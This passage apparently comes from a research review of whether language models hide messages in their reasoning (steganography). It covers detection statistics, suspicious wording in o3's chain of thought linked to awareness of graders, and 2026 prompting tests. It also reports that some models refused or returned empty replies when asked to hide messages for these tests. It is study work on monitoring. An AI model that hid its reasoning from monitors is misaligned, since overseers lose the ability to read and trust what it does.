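With 20 decoders, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 20, so each decoder would have to reach p = 0.0025. This is stricter than necessary if the decoders tend to succeed or fail together. A permutation test avoids this problem if the experimenter refits all 20 decoders after each shuffle and compares the best real score with the best score from each shuffle.

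A count of tests should include every model, task and comparison that could have produced a positive result. Karpov tested 18 combinations of model and problem type and compared the hidden channel with both filler and direct answers, for 36 tests in all. One favoured the hidden channel at the 5% level. In that test, GPT-5.4-mini solved nine equation problems only with the hidden message and two only with a direct answer (one-sided p = 0.03). With no real effects, 36 tests could produce up to 1.8 such results on average, and Karpov treats this one as chance.

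When researchers design a decoder after reading the messages, they need to check separately how often it would find a match by accident. Tailor and colleagues found some of their additional patterns with such decoders, so they searched 1,500 texts for messages that belonged to other texts. They found none, but the true rate of accidental matches for messages of this kind could still be as high as about 0.2%. Shorter messages would match by accident more often, and a one-bit message would match about half the time.

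### Odd wording in production models

Nobody has planted a payload in production models, and people usually suspect a code there because the reasoning looks strange. The best-documented case is OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning Schoen and colleagues examined in 2025. One passage reads "They can inspect vantage of conversation". In another, the model writes "makes illusions" in brackets after mentioning its reward.

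In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed several terms through o3's training, using five scenarios that test for deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common as training went on, and they also came to refer more often to something outside the scenario that might grade or oversee the model.

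This is evidence of a partly regular link between a word and a meaning. It is not evidence of concealment, because the researchers could work out the meaning from context, though only with extensive manual review. Words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" were easier to spot, and the researchers associate them with degenerate reasoning, in which the text breaks down.

Counting how o3 uses a term does not show whether the term affects its behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that plain statements such as "This looks like a test of alignment" influenced how often the model misbehaved. A similar test of "watchers" would replace the word with "graders" in some texts and with an unrelated noun in others, then let the model continue. If only the unrelated noun changed the model's behaviour, the word's meaning would probably be load-bearing. For a string of words like "illusions",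 the comparison should include other strange words, since any change to strange text might affect the model's behaviour.

Strange text can also come from the computers that run the model. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had GPT-4o rate how hard various models' reasoning was to read. The open-weight model DeepSeek R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each and had an average illegibility score of 4.30. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes repeating this experiment with the same program and questions but a different hosting company.

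| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers scored 7 or above | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

The percentages for the first host come from a recount of Jose's data and differ somewhat from the published ones. With the second host, no answer scored above 5, and the model was more accurate. A fault in how the first host had set up the model therefore probably caused the nonsense in the first experiment. Jose found the argument convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims.

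The repeat also compared the two hosts on the questions where the original reasoning was most illegible, those with an average illegibility score of at least 7. The first host's answers were wrong 78% of the time and the second's 48%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it used the same answers from the first host to select the questions and to measure that host's errors. New answers from the first host would have made the comparison fairer.

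Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning could help a model more than no reasoning but less than clear reasoning, so a lower score with illegible text does not prove that the text was useless. Jose also generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found almost no overall relationship between legibility and accuracy, although clearer reasoning went with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others. Such correlations cannot separate the effect of the text from other differences between the replies, so they do not replace a perturbation test.

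Results also depend on training settings. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that several ways of training small versions of R1 on mathematics, especially with very random sampling, produced high accuracy but also nonsensical tokens. The model may have used these tokens or succeeded despite them. Legibility scores are another source of error. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes difficulties reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model to detect it.

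Strange wording is therefore a reason to run tests, but it establishes neither a payload nor its use.

### Tests on models from 2026

In most tests for codes in 2026 models, researchers tell the model to use a code instead of looking for one in its normal reasoning. The paraphrase-and-distil tests in Anthropic's system cards are an exception, but they cover only mathematics. Karpov's result for models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 was negative. It stayed negative on two types of arithmetic problem when he stopped giving the models a table for turning digits into letters, so learning the table was not the obstacle.

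Refusals kept some models out of these tests. Karpov excluded Claude Opus 4.7 because it returned empty replies when he asked it to hide a message. He also excluded current Gemini models because he could not be sure that their internal reasoning was switched off. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of all their prompting experiments except the knapsack test because of refusals. A model that refuses to use a code on request may still be able to learn one.

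Schulz and colleagues knew of no case of steganographic reasoning in a production model. They suggest three possible reasons: training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have too little control over it, or the skill is hard to learn. Their experiments are relevant to the third.

OpenAI asked several leading models to change how they wrote their reasoning. The models did surprisingly badly, which OpenAI considers good news for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined with further training and longer reasoning. AISI has since found that newer models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows. These tests measure how well models control their reasoning when asked, but the model in the coin task learned its letters from the reward, without being asked to hide its reasoning.
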